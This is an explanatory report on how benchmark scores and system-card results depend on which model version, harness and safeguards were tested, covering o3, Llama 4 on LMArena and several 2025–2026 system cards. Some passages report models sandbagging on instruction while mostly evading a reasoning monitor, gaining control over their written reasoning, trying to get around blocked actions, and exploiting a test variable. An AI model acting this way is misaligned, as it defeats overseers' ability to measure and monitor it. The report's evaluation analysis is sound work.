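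The results for o3-mini also suggest that the test setup mattered a great deal. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts OpenAI's claim that o3-mini at high reasoning effort solved over 32% of the problems at the first attempt when it could use Python. Epoch's harness also provides Python, but Epoch measured 11% at the same effort setting. Customers could already use o3-mini, so the two organisations were probably testing the same weights, or nearly the same. The gap is 21 points, compared with 15 points for o3. Voting among many answers cannot explain it, because OpenAI was reporting first attempts. The remaining possible explanations are differences in the harness, the length of the reasoning and the set of problems.

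The weights of o3 had changed as well. In the release livestream, transcribed as Coconote's *OpenAI's New AI Models Overview*, one of the two researchers presenting the results said OpenAI had optimised the model to cost less and be more useful in general, so it was "not as benchmark optimized" as the version that produced the December scores, and there might be "some small disparities" in either direction. The researcher still thought it was a much better model, because OpenAI had tuned it for real use and it would answer faster.

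It is impossible to tell how much the new weights contributed to the lower FrontierMath score, because nobody has published scores for both versions under the same conditions. The best available comparison is between Epoch's 10% and the dark part of OpenAI's bar. If the dark part did show o3 with ordinary compute, the released model scored slightly higher than the December one, although on different problems and in another harness. The FrontierMath results are therefore poor evidence that OpenAI released a model weaker at mathematics than the one it had announced. However, they strongly suggest that the released o3 would solve fewer than a quarter of such problems in normal use, contrary to what a customer might have expected.

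Some critics suspected instead that OpenAI had trained the model on the benchmark's solutions, because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has access to the solutions for all but 50 that Epoch was holding back. The Decoder reports a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said that Epoch could not vouch for it before testing the model independently. Epoch's 10% result is weak evidence against the suspicion, because a model that had learned the solutions would probably have scored higher. It does not settle the matter, since Epoch tested a different version of the model.

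### ARC Prize's retest

ARC-AGI-1, the first of ARC Prize's puzzle benchmarks, offers a better comparison because the test stayed the same. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the model must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize tested both versions of o3 on the same 100 unpublished tasks. It described the first test in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) and the second in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

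| Version and setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| December preview, 6 samples per task | 75.7% | $26 |
| December preview, 1,024 samples per task | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Released o3, low effort | 41% | $1.22 (on ARC-AGI-2) |
| Released o3, medium effort | 53% | $2.52 (on ARC-AGI-2) |

ARC Prize listed the released model's costs only for ARC-AGI-2, a harder benchmark of the same kind. The preview's December 2024 costs are estimates, because OpenAI never sold it. ARC Prize has recalculated them twice, first with o1-pro's prices and since December 2025 with o3-pro's, at $80 per million tokens. The token counts are more reliable. With 1,024 samples, the preview used 5.7 billion tokens on 100 tasks, or 57 million per task, about 570 times the limit that Epoch seems to have set for a FrontierMath problem. ARC Prize noted in 2024 that it could pay a person about $5 to solve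 a task.

ARC Prize states that the released o3 and the preview were different models, which OpenAI confirmed when it released o3. The released model accepts images, while the preview handled only text. OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and other products, and customers could not buy as much compute as the preview had used.

The training data differed too. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks. It had not trained the released o3 directly on ARC-AGI data, although the model had probably seen some of the public tasks elsewhere. Training on the public tasks is legitimate, since they exist for that purpose and the 100 test tasks are separate. But it gave the preview practice at this type of puzzle, and in December ARC Prize could not say how much this had helped because it had not yet tested a version without that training.

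At medium effort, the o3 released to customers scored much lower than either result OpenAI had advertised. It scored almost 23 points below the cheaper December setting. ARC Prize counted seven unanswered tasks as wrong, but this explains only a little of the gap, since o3 solved just 57% of the tasks it did answer.

However, the retest cannot show that OpenAI made the model less intelligent by turning it into a product, because the weights, the training data and the compute all changed. Separating their effects would require running the released o3 with six samples per task, or the preview at an ordinary setting, and ARC Prize reported neither. The released model's best score is also unknown, because at high effort o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard since the tasks answered first tended to be easier.

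The researcher's remark about small disparities was accurate for some other benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, OpenAI reported 87.7% in December and just over 83% in April. The ratings for competitive programming were about the same, at 2,727 and just over 2,700. On ARC-AGI-1, the released model fell well short of the preview, at least at the settings ARC Prize could test. ARC Prize still called o3 at medium effort the strongest publicly available model it had tested.

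OpenAI used the name o3 for both versions. The text of its launch post, OpenAI (2025), does not mention FrontierMath or ARC-AGI, so customers who remembered the December scores would not have learned from it that those scores no longer applied. On the day of the release, ARC Prize added a notice to the top of its December article to say that the new o3 was not the model it had tested. In its April article, it called the earlier version "o3-preview".

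## The Llama 4 leaderboard variant and the rules that followed, April 2025 onward

In its launch post for Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025, Meta advertised the leaderboard rating of one version of the model and offered a different version for download. Customers had some reason to expect a difference with OpenAI's o3, because almost four months passed between its first scores and its release, but Meta left no such interval.

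### How LMArena rates models

The rating came from LMArena, a public website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. A visitor enters a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Nobody checks the answers against a key, so the votes reflect people's preferences, which can depend on tone and layout as well as correctness.

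Ranking models by their share of wins would be unfair to those that happened to meet strong opponents. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain that LMArena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that is also common in sports rankings. It finds the set of ratings that best fits all the votes together. If model A has the rating *R*<sub>A</sub> and model B has *R*<sub>B</sub>, the probability that A wins a vote is

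*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400)).

A model that leads by 100 points should win 64% of votes against its rival, and one that leads by 20 points should win 53%. Many models have similar ratings, so a difference that a user would hardly notice can move a model several places in the ranking. People often call the rating an Elo score, after the chess system that the site used at first.

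### What Meta disclosed and what readers noticed

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) opens with five takeaways. In the third, Meta says Maverick has a best-in-class ratio of performance to cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". In the fifth, it invites readers to download Maverick. Meta does not mention the experimental version again in the post or explain how it differs from the downloadable one.

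The wording was accurate and appeared near the top of the post, but readers could understand it only if they already knew that the "experimental chat version" was a separate model. The claim about cost was also doubtful, because customers could not get the version whose performance Meta cited. That version also wrote longer answers, which cost more to produce.

The rating put Maverick in second place, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nathan Lambert then reported in *Llama 4*, a post in his AI newsletter Interconnects, that many users found the model they had downloaded behaved drastically differently from the one on the leaderboard, even with the system prompt Meta recommended. He pointed to the sentence in the launch post as the explanation and called it sneaky. He also thought Meta had slighted its community by not releasing the model behind its main result.

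The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that Meta described the leaderboard version in its materials as "optimized for conversationality". Simon Willison, an independent researcher who had been impressed by its second-place ranking, told The Verge that the score was worthless to him: "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on." He also blamed himself for not reading the small print.

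Meta had labelled the model "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" on the leaderboard. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* accepts that label as correct, but points out that there was no notice that the result did not apply to the freely available model. Developers choosing a model could tell from the label that this one was unfinished or unusual, but they needed to know that it was unavailable.

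### What the votes showed

In a statement on 8 April, reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta's interpretation of LMArena's policy did not match what the site expected from developers. LMArena promised to update the policy and add the downloadable version to the leaderboard. It also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's head-to-head comparisons, which the site calls battles, including the prompts, answers and votes.

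In these battles, the experimental Maverick consistently gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* describes the public version as more concise.

LMArena can partly correct for such habits with style control. It fits the same statistical model to the votes, but adds terms for differences in length and formatting between the two answers. A model's rating then estimates how often it would win if both answers had the same style. LMArena found that length mattered most. With style control on, the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth.

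The downloadable version did much worse. On 12 April, The Decoder reported that it ranked 32nd. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model* notes that it placed behind older competitors such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

If the whole advantage had come from length and formatting, the corrected rank would probably have been closer to 32nd than to fifth. The extra tuning may also have improved the content of the answers, at least in voters' judgment, or the correction may have missed part of the style. LMArena suspected that emojis and a positive tone might sway voters as much as layout does, and Arena's *Sentiment Control* describes an extended version of the method that accounts for both. The ranks alone cannot show which explanation is right, because a few points can move a model many places in the crowded middle of the table.

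For the same reason, 32nd place makes the downloadable model look weaker than it was. The Decoder points out that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the time. On a composite index of seven standard tests from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, the downloadable Maverick scored 49, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and behind DeepSeek's V3 at 53. Maverick did poorly on long documents, scoring 28.1% on a test of story comprehension at 120,000 tokens, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

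### Meta's denial and LeCun's later remark

A Meta spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was optimised for chat and "also performs well on LMArena". She did not say why Meta had cited the variant's rating in the launch post for a different model. The Verge and heise online noted that LMArena's rules did not explicitly forbid customised versions.

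Meta's firmest denial was of a separate rumour that it had trained Llama 4 on the answers to benchmark tests. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said that this was "simply not true" and that the company would never do it. He attributed the uneven quality that users saw to hosting services that had not yet set the models up properly. His launch message, which Willison also reproduced, had repeated the post's claim about 1417 word for word.

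Some of the early disappointment did have such mundane causes. Artificial Analysis raised the score of the smaller Llama 4 Scout from 36 to 43 after it began accepting answers in a format it had previously marked wrong. Maverick gained only one point from the same change. But the downloadable Maverick and the experimental one were different models, so fixing a hosting service could not have turned one into the other.

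As he left Meta, its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the Financial Times that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. LeCun also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization" afterwards, according to Small's article of 5 January 2026, *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as 'Young' and 'Inexperienced'*.

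LeCun was not a neutral witness, since he was leaving Meta after more than a decade to start his own company, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports, and he criticised its new AI leadership in the same interview. Still, his account fits what Meta had disclosed about LMArena. If "different benchmarks" includes the other tests in the launch post, he was alleging more than Meta had acknowledged in April, which was only the LMArena variant. He did not accuse the team of training on test answers.

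### Private testing before the launch

The experimental Maverick was probably one of many candidates. Before researchers counted them, a reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter suspected that Meta had entered at least seven prototypes and noted that the best of seven random results tends to be much higher than their average.

Singh and colleagues investigated the practice at the end of April 2025. They combined several datasets covering about two million battles, 243 models and 42 developers from January 2024 to April 2025. To find models that developers were testing under code names, they also collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all in March, and ten to Google. Another 16 from Meta appeared on the leaderboard for image questions, bringing Meta's total to 43. They found no private tests by academic labs.

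A developer that tests in this way learns each variant's rating privately and can withdraw the weak ones and publish the best. Singh and colleagues showed that Meta had this opportunity, but they could not see the ratings of its private variants, so they did not show that 1417 was the highest of 27.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began the study after one of their own models seemed to appear in fewer battles than proprietary ones.

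They also ran an experiment with Cohere's models. First they submitted the same checkpoint of Aya-Vision-8B twice under different names. The two copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Then they submitted two variants of Aya-Vision-32B that had performed about equally well in internal tests. These received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

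### How choosing the best variant raises a rating

The result for the identical copies shows that chance alone can move a model up the table. Suppose that a developer has *N* variants that are all equally good, with a true rating of 1400. Each measured rating is the true one plus random error, because a limited number of people vote. Ratings in the Cohere experiment had margins of roughly ±20 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10 if the margins cover 95% of the error. When the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected value of the highest measured rating is

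1400 + 10 × *c*<sub>*N*</sub>,

where *c*<sub>*N*</sub> is the average maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Variants tested | *c*<sub>*N*</sub> | Expected best rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1400 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1406 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1412 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1415 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 1420 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1422 |

A developer that tests 27 variants and publishes the best can expect a gain of 20 points without improving anything. The gain grows more slowly with each added variant, so a limit of three or five variants would still leave about half of it.

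More votes reduce the error in a model's rating. Against evenly matched opponents, the rating's standard deviation is about 347/√*n* points after *n* votes, so the margins in this example correspond to roughly 1,200 votes. New votes also dilute the error that helped the winning variant get selected. If that variant stays on the site and collects another 1,200 votes, its expected advantage falls from 20 points to 10, and after 10,800 new votes in total it falls to two.

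In practice the variants also differ in quality, so selection favors some that really are better at winning votes. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points around 1400, while the measurement error stays at 10. The highest-rated of 27 variants would then have an expected measured rating of about 1445. About 36 of the 45 points above 1400 would be real, and nine would be luck. Customers would benefit from the 36 points only if they received that variant and shared the tastes of the site's voters.

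The paper's estimates of the gain are much larger and inconsistent. In one passage, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten variants, and in another, about 50 points for twenty. The higher figure would require a standard deviation of about 65 points among the variants, which seems too large for versions of one model, given that the two 32B variants in their experiment were 38 points apart.

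### What LMArena conceded and disputed

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejected the 100-point figure because the researchers had themselves chosen the spread of ratings in their simulation. It put the effect of private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink towards zero as new votes arrived. The calculation above gives about 14 points for 50 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each, so LMArena's figure is plausible for the part of the gain that comes from luck.

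LMArena also argued that any larger gain must come from real improvements, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best models. This defence is reasonable when a developer releases the model that won, but it does not apply to Llama 4, because Meta published the rating of one variant and released a different one.

The two sides' disagreement about the identical checkpoints was mostly one of emphasis. LMArena correctly said that the difference between the two ratings was within the expected statistical noise. But that noise was enough to put four other models between them, and a developer with many entries can exploit it.

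LMArena denied that it favoured large companies. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. It also denied having an unstated policy, since it had published rules on unreleased models in March 2024. But it promised to state explicitly that every developer may test multiple variants. This suggests the existing rules had not made that clear, which would have favoured developers who already knew.

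It also agreed to mark which models it had retired from battles. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would call the released model's rating "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes after release. It did not accept the researchers' main proposals, which were to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time.

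LMArena wrote in its reply that it had always published results only for publicly available models. That is hard to reconcile with the Llama 4 case. Although Meta chose a misleading way to advertise the experimental Maverick's rating, LMArena had itself published the rating, which put the model in second place on its public leaderboard.

The other disputes concerned data. Developers can use the prompts and votes from battles to improve their models, and Singh and colleagues estimated that fully open-source models had received only 8.9% of this data. LMArena objected that a nearly identical figure left out models with downloadable weights, such as Llama and Gemma, and put the share for all open models at 40.9%. The paper counts those models separately at 29.7%, which brings its total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's. Singh and colleagues also found that training on data from the site raised a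 model's win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that this result does not show how much a model would gain on the live site, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge.

Private testing remained popular. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests, compared with more than 400 public models. LMArena defends the tests as a way for developers to learn what to release.

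### Which version may hold a public rank

LMArena changed its rules in stages. A mid-2025 version of its *Chatbot Arena Policy* limited the public leaderboard to models with downloadable weights, a public API or a widely accessible service, and expressly allowed developers to test multiple variants before release. In its policy of 8 September 2025, LMArena (2025) added that ratings from anonymous testing would count as preliminary until the released model had enough fresh votes. This rule covers more models than the promise in the reply, which applied only to developers with more than ten parallel tests, but it no longer specifies how many votes are needed. Neither version required the tested model to match the released one.

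Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026, last updated 30 April) closes this gap for ratings that appear before a model's general release. The developer must offer the model to visitors in direct chat on Arena and publicly commit to releasing it within two weeks of the score. It must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. Arena removes the entry until it can test again if the released model differs, or if the developer misses the deadline or withdraws access within 30 days.

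Under these rules, Meta could not have kept the experimental Maverick on the leaderboard while releasing only the other version. But Arena still has to partly trust the developer. It can run published weights itself and compare, while with a model behind an API it sees only the answers. The April 2026 rules also let the developer choose a system prompt for evaluating a public model, so the same weights could behave differently for a customer who uses another prompt.

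Leaderboard entries have become more specific about what voters saw. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that Arena renamed "grok-4-fast" to "grok-4-fast-chat" in December 2025 to identify the variant, and added a date to an older version of an xAI image model in March 2026. In June 2026, Arena replaced a preview of Qwen3.7 Plus with the released model on its leaderboard for image questions. Many names now include the reasoning effort, and some the harness.

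An undated version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, is probably newer, because it covers the agent tests whose leaderboard Arena launched in June 2026. It restricts the leaderboard to developers' own foundation models that are generally available to the global public, and it omits the sentence that let developers choose a system prompt. It still requires written confirmation for early releases. Developers may still test several variants anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw any variants they do not want to release.

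## How system cards identify the version tested, 2025 to 2026

Arena can refuse to list a model until its developer confirms that the tested and released versions are identical. For a system card, the developer runs most of the tests, writes up the results and decides how precisely to identify the version that produced each result. That precision still varies a lot, even between cards from the same company.

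The table below covers xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). "Not stated" means that the card omits the information. "Not found" is a weaker claim, because the information may be in a footnote, an appendix or a section where few readers would look. Three cards from two companies are too few to judge the whole industry.

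| Question | Grok 4 Fast, September 2025 | GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which checkpoint did the developer test? | A "near-final release checkpoint" for every test, with no name | "Final checkpoints" for the finding on self-improvement; not found for other tests | Not found for most of OpenAI's own tests |
| Which variant or safeguards did each test use? | Safeguards removed for dual-use tests | Given for some tests | Given for many tests |
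| What changed between testing and release? | Not stated | Not found | Not found |
| Did the developer repeat tests on the release version? | Not stated | Not found | Not found, although OpenAI retried known jailbreaks |
| Which versions of older models appear for comparison? | None in the results | The latest versions | Possibly later versions than at launch |
| How does the card record later edits? | Date of last update | Date of an update to one section | Dated change log |

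OpenAI had done better with o1, at least after the fact. In December 2024, it named the model's two main checkpoints and described the training between them. The main text of the Astra card, published 21 months later, has no comparable passage.

OpenAI was more careful about the software that Astra attacked. In one test, its experts asked Astra to find unknown flaws in a web browser and turn them into a working attack, which took 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the public version's protections, so they had Astra adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Repeating automated tests on a model's release version would similarly remove doubts about whether results from its checkpoints still hold.

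### One sentence for every test

xAI identified the version of Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper and faster relative of Grok 4, in a single sentence. xAI wrote that it had conducted all the evaluations in the card on "a near-final release checkpoint". Readers therefore don't have to work out which result belongs to which checkpoint, as they did with o1. But they learn nothing about how much training followed, or what it was for.

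Whether the tested checkpoint matches the release version matters more for some results than for others. Grok 4 Fast answered almost none of the harmful requests in xAI's refusal test, even with jailbreaks. That rate had little room to improve but could get worse, so readers would want to know whether later training weakened the refusals. On BioLP-Bench, the test of laboratory protocols that OpenAI also used for o1, the checkpoint scored 39.0%, about the same as the expert average of 38.4% in the o1 card. A small later gain could have put the release version clearly above the experts. However, xAI based its low-risk assessment on its filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons as well as on low scores.

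Identifying the checkpoint also doesn't tell readers how the model was configured, and the card's statements about Grok 4 Fast's configuration contradict each other. In one passage, xAI says that instructing the model to be honest in its system prompt reduces deception, and that it has done this in Grok 4 Fast. In a later passage, it says that the deployed system prompt contains no explicit instruction of this kind. On MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, Grok 4 Fast gave dishonest answers 47% of the time when it reasoned first and 63% when it did not. With an honesty instruction, the rates fell to 21% and 54%. The higher rates apparently describe the product, but someone who read only the first passage would assume that the lower ones do.

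OpenAI used the phrase "final checkpoints" for GPT-5.4 Thinking. This is more reassuring than "near-final" because it suggests that training was over, but it is still ambiguous. The plural could refer to several candidates from the end of training, and customers received only one of them.

### Labels on individual tests

In the Astra card, OpenAI describes the configuration used for each test. It measured unsafe answers in difficult conversations without its products' safeguards, such as classifiers that block harmful text, so customers should see fewer unsafe answers than these results suggest. For users under 18, it tested the model with the relevant protections on. In its deception tests, it left out a standard prompt that all its own products include to discourage deception. The results may therefore overstate deception in ChatGPT, but they are closer to what a developer would get through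 the API without an equivalent prompt.

The most useful labels come with results for both configurations. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces and counted how often they caused harm, such as making unauthorised purchases or leaking data. It ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when it must ask the user before acting. Users get the policy by default.

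| Model | Harmful outcomes without the policy | Harmful outcomes with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Sol depended heavily on the policy, whereas Astra behaved almost as well without it. Astra would have seemed more than five times as safe as its predecessor if OpenAI had published only the first column, and less than three times as safe if it had published only the second. The first column is a better measure of the models themselves, while the second is closer to what users experience.

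Even a precise version label may not describe what every customer uses. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions, but not in the Chat Completions API, one of the interfaces for developers. A result obtained with monitoring on would be weak evidence about the model's use through that API.

OpenAI's labels identify the configuration tested much better than the weights. For most of its own tests, OpenAI calls the model Astra. For some outside evaluations, it specifies a "near-final" version, a pre-release checkpoint or a "safeguards-enabled" one. Readers therefore know that several checkpoints existed, but cannot tell which produced most of OpenAI's own figures.

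The scores that system cards list for older models, as a comparison, also depend on the version tested. For the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI tested the latest versions of older models and warned that their scores might differ slightly from those at launch. This is fair to customers, who choose between the models as they are now. But a reader who wants to know how much a model improved on its predecessor at launch cannot simply take one score from each card.

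The test may also change. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI added results from slightly updated versions of five alignment tests. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum reasoning effort tried to get around a blocked action in 5% of runs of the original version and 7.3% of runs of the updated one. Astra made no such attempts in either version. OpenAI noted the update in the change log, so readers can avoid mistaking a change in the test for a change in the model. The GPT-5.4 card, by contrast, gives the date of an update in a note above the section on the model's reasoning but doesn't describe what changed.

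### Testing for dangerous capabilities without refusals

Better safety training makes a model appear less capable, because refusals can hide what it is able to do. But someone who steals the weights can remove the refusals by training the model further. Developers mainly deal with this by switching off the safeguards around the model, testing a helpful-only variant, or correcting the score for refusals.

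OpenAI counted every refusal it detected as a correct answer when deciding whether Astra could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. If a model answers a share *c* of the questions correctly and refuses a share *r*, this raises its score from *c* to *c* + *r*. The result is an upper limit, because the model might have answered some of the refused questions incorrectly. A less extreme correction leaves out the refused questions and gives *c*/(1 − *r*), which assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the others. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, reported scores of this kind.

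The table shows how much the choice matters. The middle column can be calculated from the two columns beside it, provided no refusal earned credit in the raw score.

| Test | Raw score | Refusals left out | Refusals counted as correct | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published protocols | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
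| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The correction moves Astra across a threshold only on the test of tacit knowledge, which people usually acquire through hands-on work. Without the correction, OpenAI would have concluded that Astra fell well short of the experts on that test. On the other three tests, either column leads to the same conclusion.

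Counting refusals as correct is the cautious choice for a decision about safeguards, but it makes comparisons between models unreliable, because a model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and attributes large jumps in some scores mostly to safety training rather than greater ability.

Readers therefore need to know whether a score includes the correction. In an appendix on GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that followed Astra, OpenAI reports a single tacit knowledge score of 79.2%, just below the 80% threshold. The table does not show whether the score counts refusals as correct. The omission did not affect the safeguards, because OpenAI treated the model as highly capable in biology anyway.

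For more advanced threats, such as an expert designing a new pathogen, OpenAI tested a helpful-only variant. It gives results for both that variant and ordinary Astra on three new tests, which measure related skills that are less dangerous in themselves:

| Test | Ordinary Astra | Helpful-only variant | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of changes to a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
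| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of viruses that infect bacteria (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The helpful-only variant scored slightly better on two tests and slightly worse on the third. The differences may be due to chance, but the variant also has different weights, and the training that removes refusals can affect other skills. For the protein test, OpenAI reported the higher of the two scores in its main results, which is sensible when the aim is to estimate the worst case. Neither version came close to a threshold, so the conclusion is the same for both. If the scores had been closer to the thresholds, it would have mattered which checkpoint the variant came from, but OpenAI describes it only as "a new helpful-only model".

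xAI says in the Grok 4 Fast card that it removed safeguards for its dual-use tests, which cover knowledge that is useful both for research and for weapons. It does not say which safeguards. Switching off filters and deleting safety instructions from the system prompt would leave the refusals that xAI had trained into the weights. Since xAI says that all its tests used the same near-final checkpoint, this is probably what it did, and some refusals may still have lowered the scores.

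None of these methods helps if a model deliberately underperforms, or "sandbags". Astra's accuracy on a test of dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9% when OpenAI instructed it to do badly. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning detected fewer than 11% of the answers Astra had deliberately spoiled. Because Astra was following instructions, these results are evidence that it can sandbag, but not that it intends to.

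In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that Astra's successor held back on biology tests. That could explain why OpenAI's own tests showed little progress while one outside evaluator found large improvements. But the tests may instead have measured different skills, and another outside group found both gains and losses.

### One model under different safeguards

Developers sometimes sell the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos and Fable have separate names, but OpenAI describes Mythos as Fable with fewer safeguards. If that is right, a Mythos score is reasonable evidence of what Fable's weights can do. It should also be a good guide to what Fable customers will get on ordinary mathematics problems, but it can be badly misleading in cybersecurity or biology, where the safeguards apply.

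OpenAI uses one name for Astra and varies the access. Verified security professionals can apply for Daybreak Blue, a setting with fewer cyber restrictions. OpenAI measured how many tasks Astra completed in each setting:

| Type of request | Astra with standard access | Astra with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulate an attack to test defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

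Test results from one setting would be almost useless for predicting results in the other. OpenAI also trained Astra to apply a stricter refusal boundary, which the company switches on for accounts that seem high-risk. The name Astra therefore covers at least three levels of restriction.

Customers can tell from separate names that two products will behave differently, but they may not realize that the products share a model. If the products have the same name, customers may not expect the difference in behavior. Either approach is acceptable if the developer states which safeguards were active for each result, as OpenAI did in this comparison.

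Restrictions can also change during testing. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted the refusal boundaries of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks decline. He welcomes the plain admission and notes that the change only partly solved the problem. To interpret a jailbreak score for either model, readers need to know whether it was measured before or after the adjustment.

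### Scores with a fallback model

Safeguards also complicate ordinary benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, it compared the model with Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional assignments. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company claimed a lead of 5.5 points at 5% of the cost.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. Those nine are unlikely to be random, since a fallback usually takes over when the first model refuses or a safeguard blocks it.

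A short calculation shows how much the exclusion could matter. Let *A* be Astra's average score on all 122 tasks and *y* its average on the nine that Fable's score leaves out. On the 113 tasks that both scores cover, Astra's lead is

5.5 + 9(*A* − *y*)/113.

If Astra averaged 50 points overall, its lead on the shared tasks could be anywhere from about 1.5 points, if it scored perfectly on the nine tasks, to about 9.5, if it failed them all. The lead would disappear only if Astra had scored 69 points higher on those nine tasks than its overall average, which is impossible if that average was above 31. Astra was therefore probably ahead, but the size of the lead is less certain than the claim suggests.

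A tester can score tasks that pass to a fallback model in at least three ways. Suppose a model averages 60 points on the 113 tasks it handles itself, and the fallback model averages 40 on the other nine. Leaving out the nine tasks gives a score of 60, which measures the first model's skill on the tasks it handles. Counting the fallback's answers gives 58.5, which is the right figure for a customer whose product includes the fallback. Giving no credit for the nine tasks gives 55.6, which is what a customer without a fallback would get.

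All three are defensible if the tester explains the choice and applies it to every model in a comparison. Readers cannot assume that the choice stays the same from one benchmark to the next. In the launch post for the first GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted a fallback model's answers in a Claude score on health questions.

OpenAI also used different reasoning settings for the two models, comparing Astra at "xhigh" with Fable at its maximum, IBTimes UK reports. The maximum setting probably helped Fable's score, because more reasoning usually improves results. But it also made Fable look more expensive, so the claim about cost partly reflects OpenAI's choice of settings.

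### Results from many snapshots

A developer can also test a model repeatedly during training and publish the trend. OpenAI did this for a few of Astra's properties and found that the model's ability to control its written reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. The increase is worrying because developers read that reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Testing only the finished model could not have shown when the ability appeared.

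Repeated testing can also expose faults in a test. In one biology task, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins bind to a target, and was not told how many were correct. OpenAI noticed that some interim checkpoints inferred that only one was correct, because a variable in the test environment contained the words "single_true". OpenAI is retiring the test partly for this reason.

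When testing for dangerous capabilities, a developer can easily use results from many snapshots cautiously by basing its decision on the highest score. Tests of behaviour are harder to interpret. In its 2025 system card for Claude 4, Anthropic described testing many snapshots for signs of misalignment, such as a model deceiving users or pursuing its own goals. If a developer keeps testing and adjusting until a snapshot passes, the released model is certain to have passed, so the result is weaker evidence of whether the model is safe.

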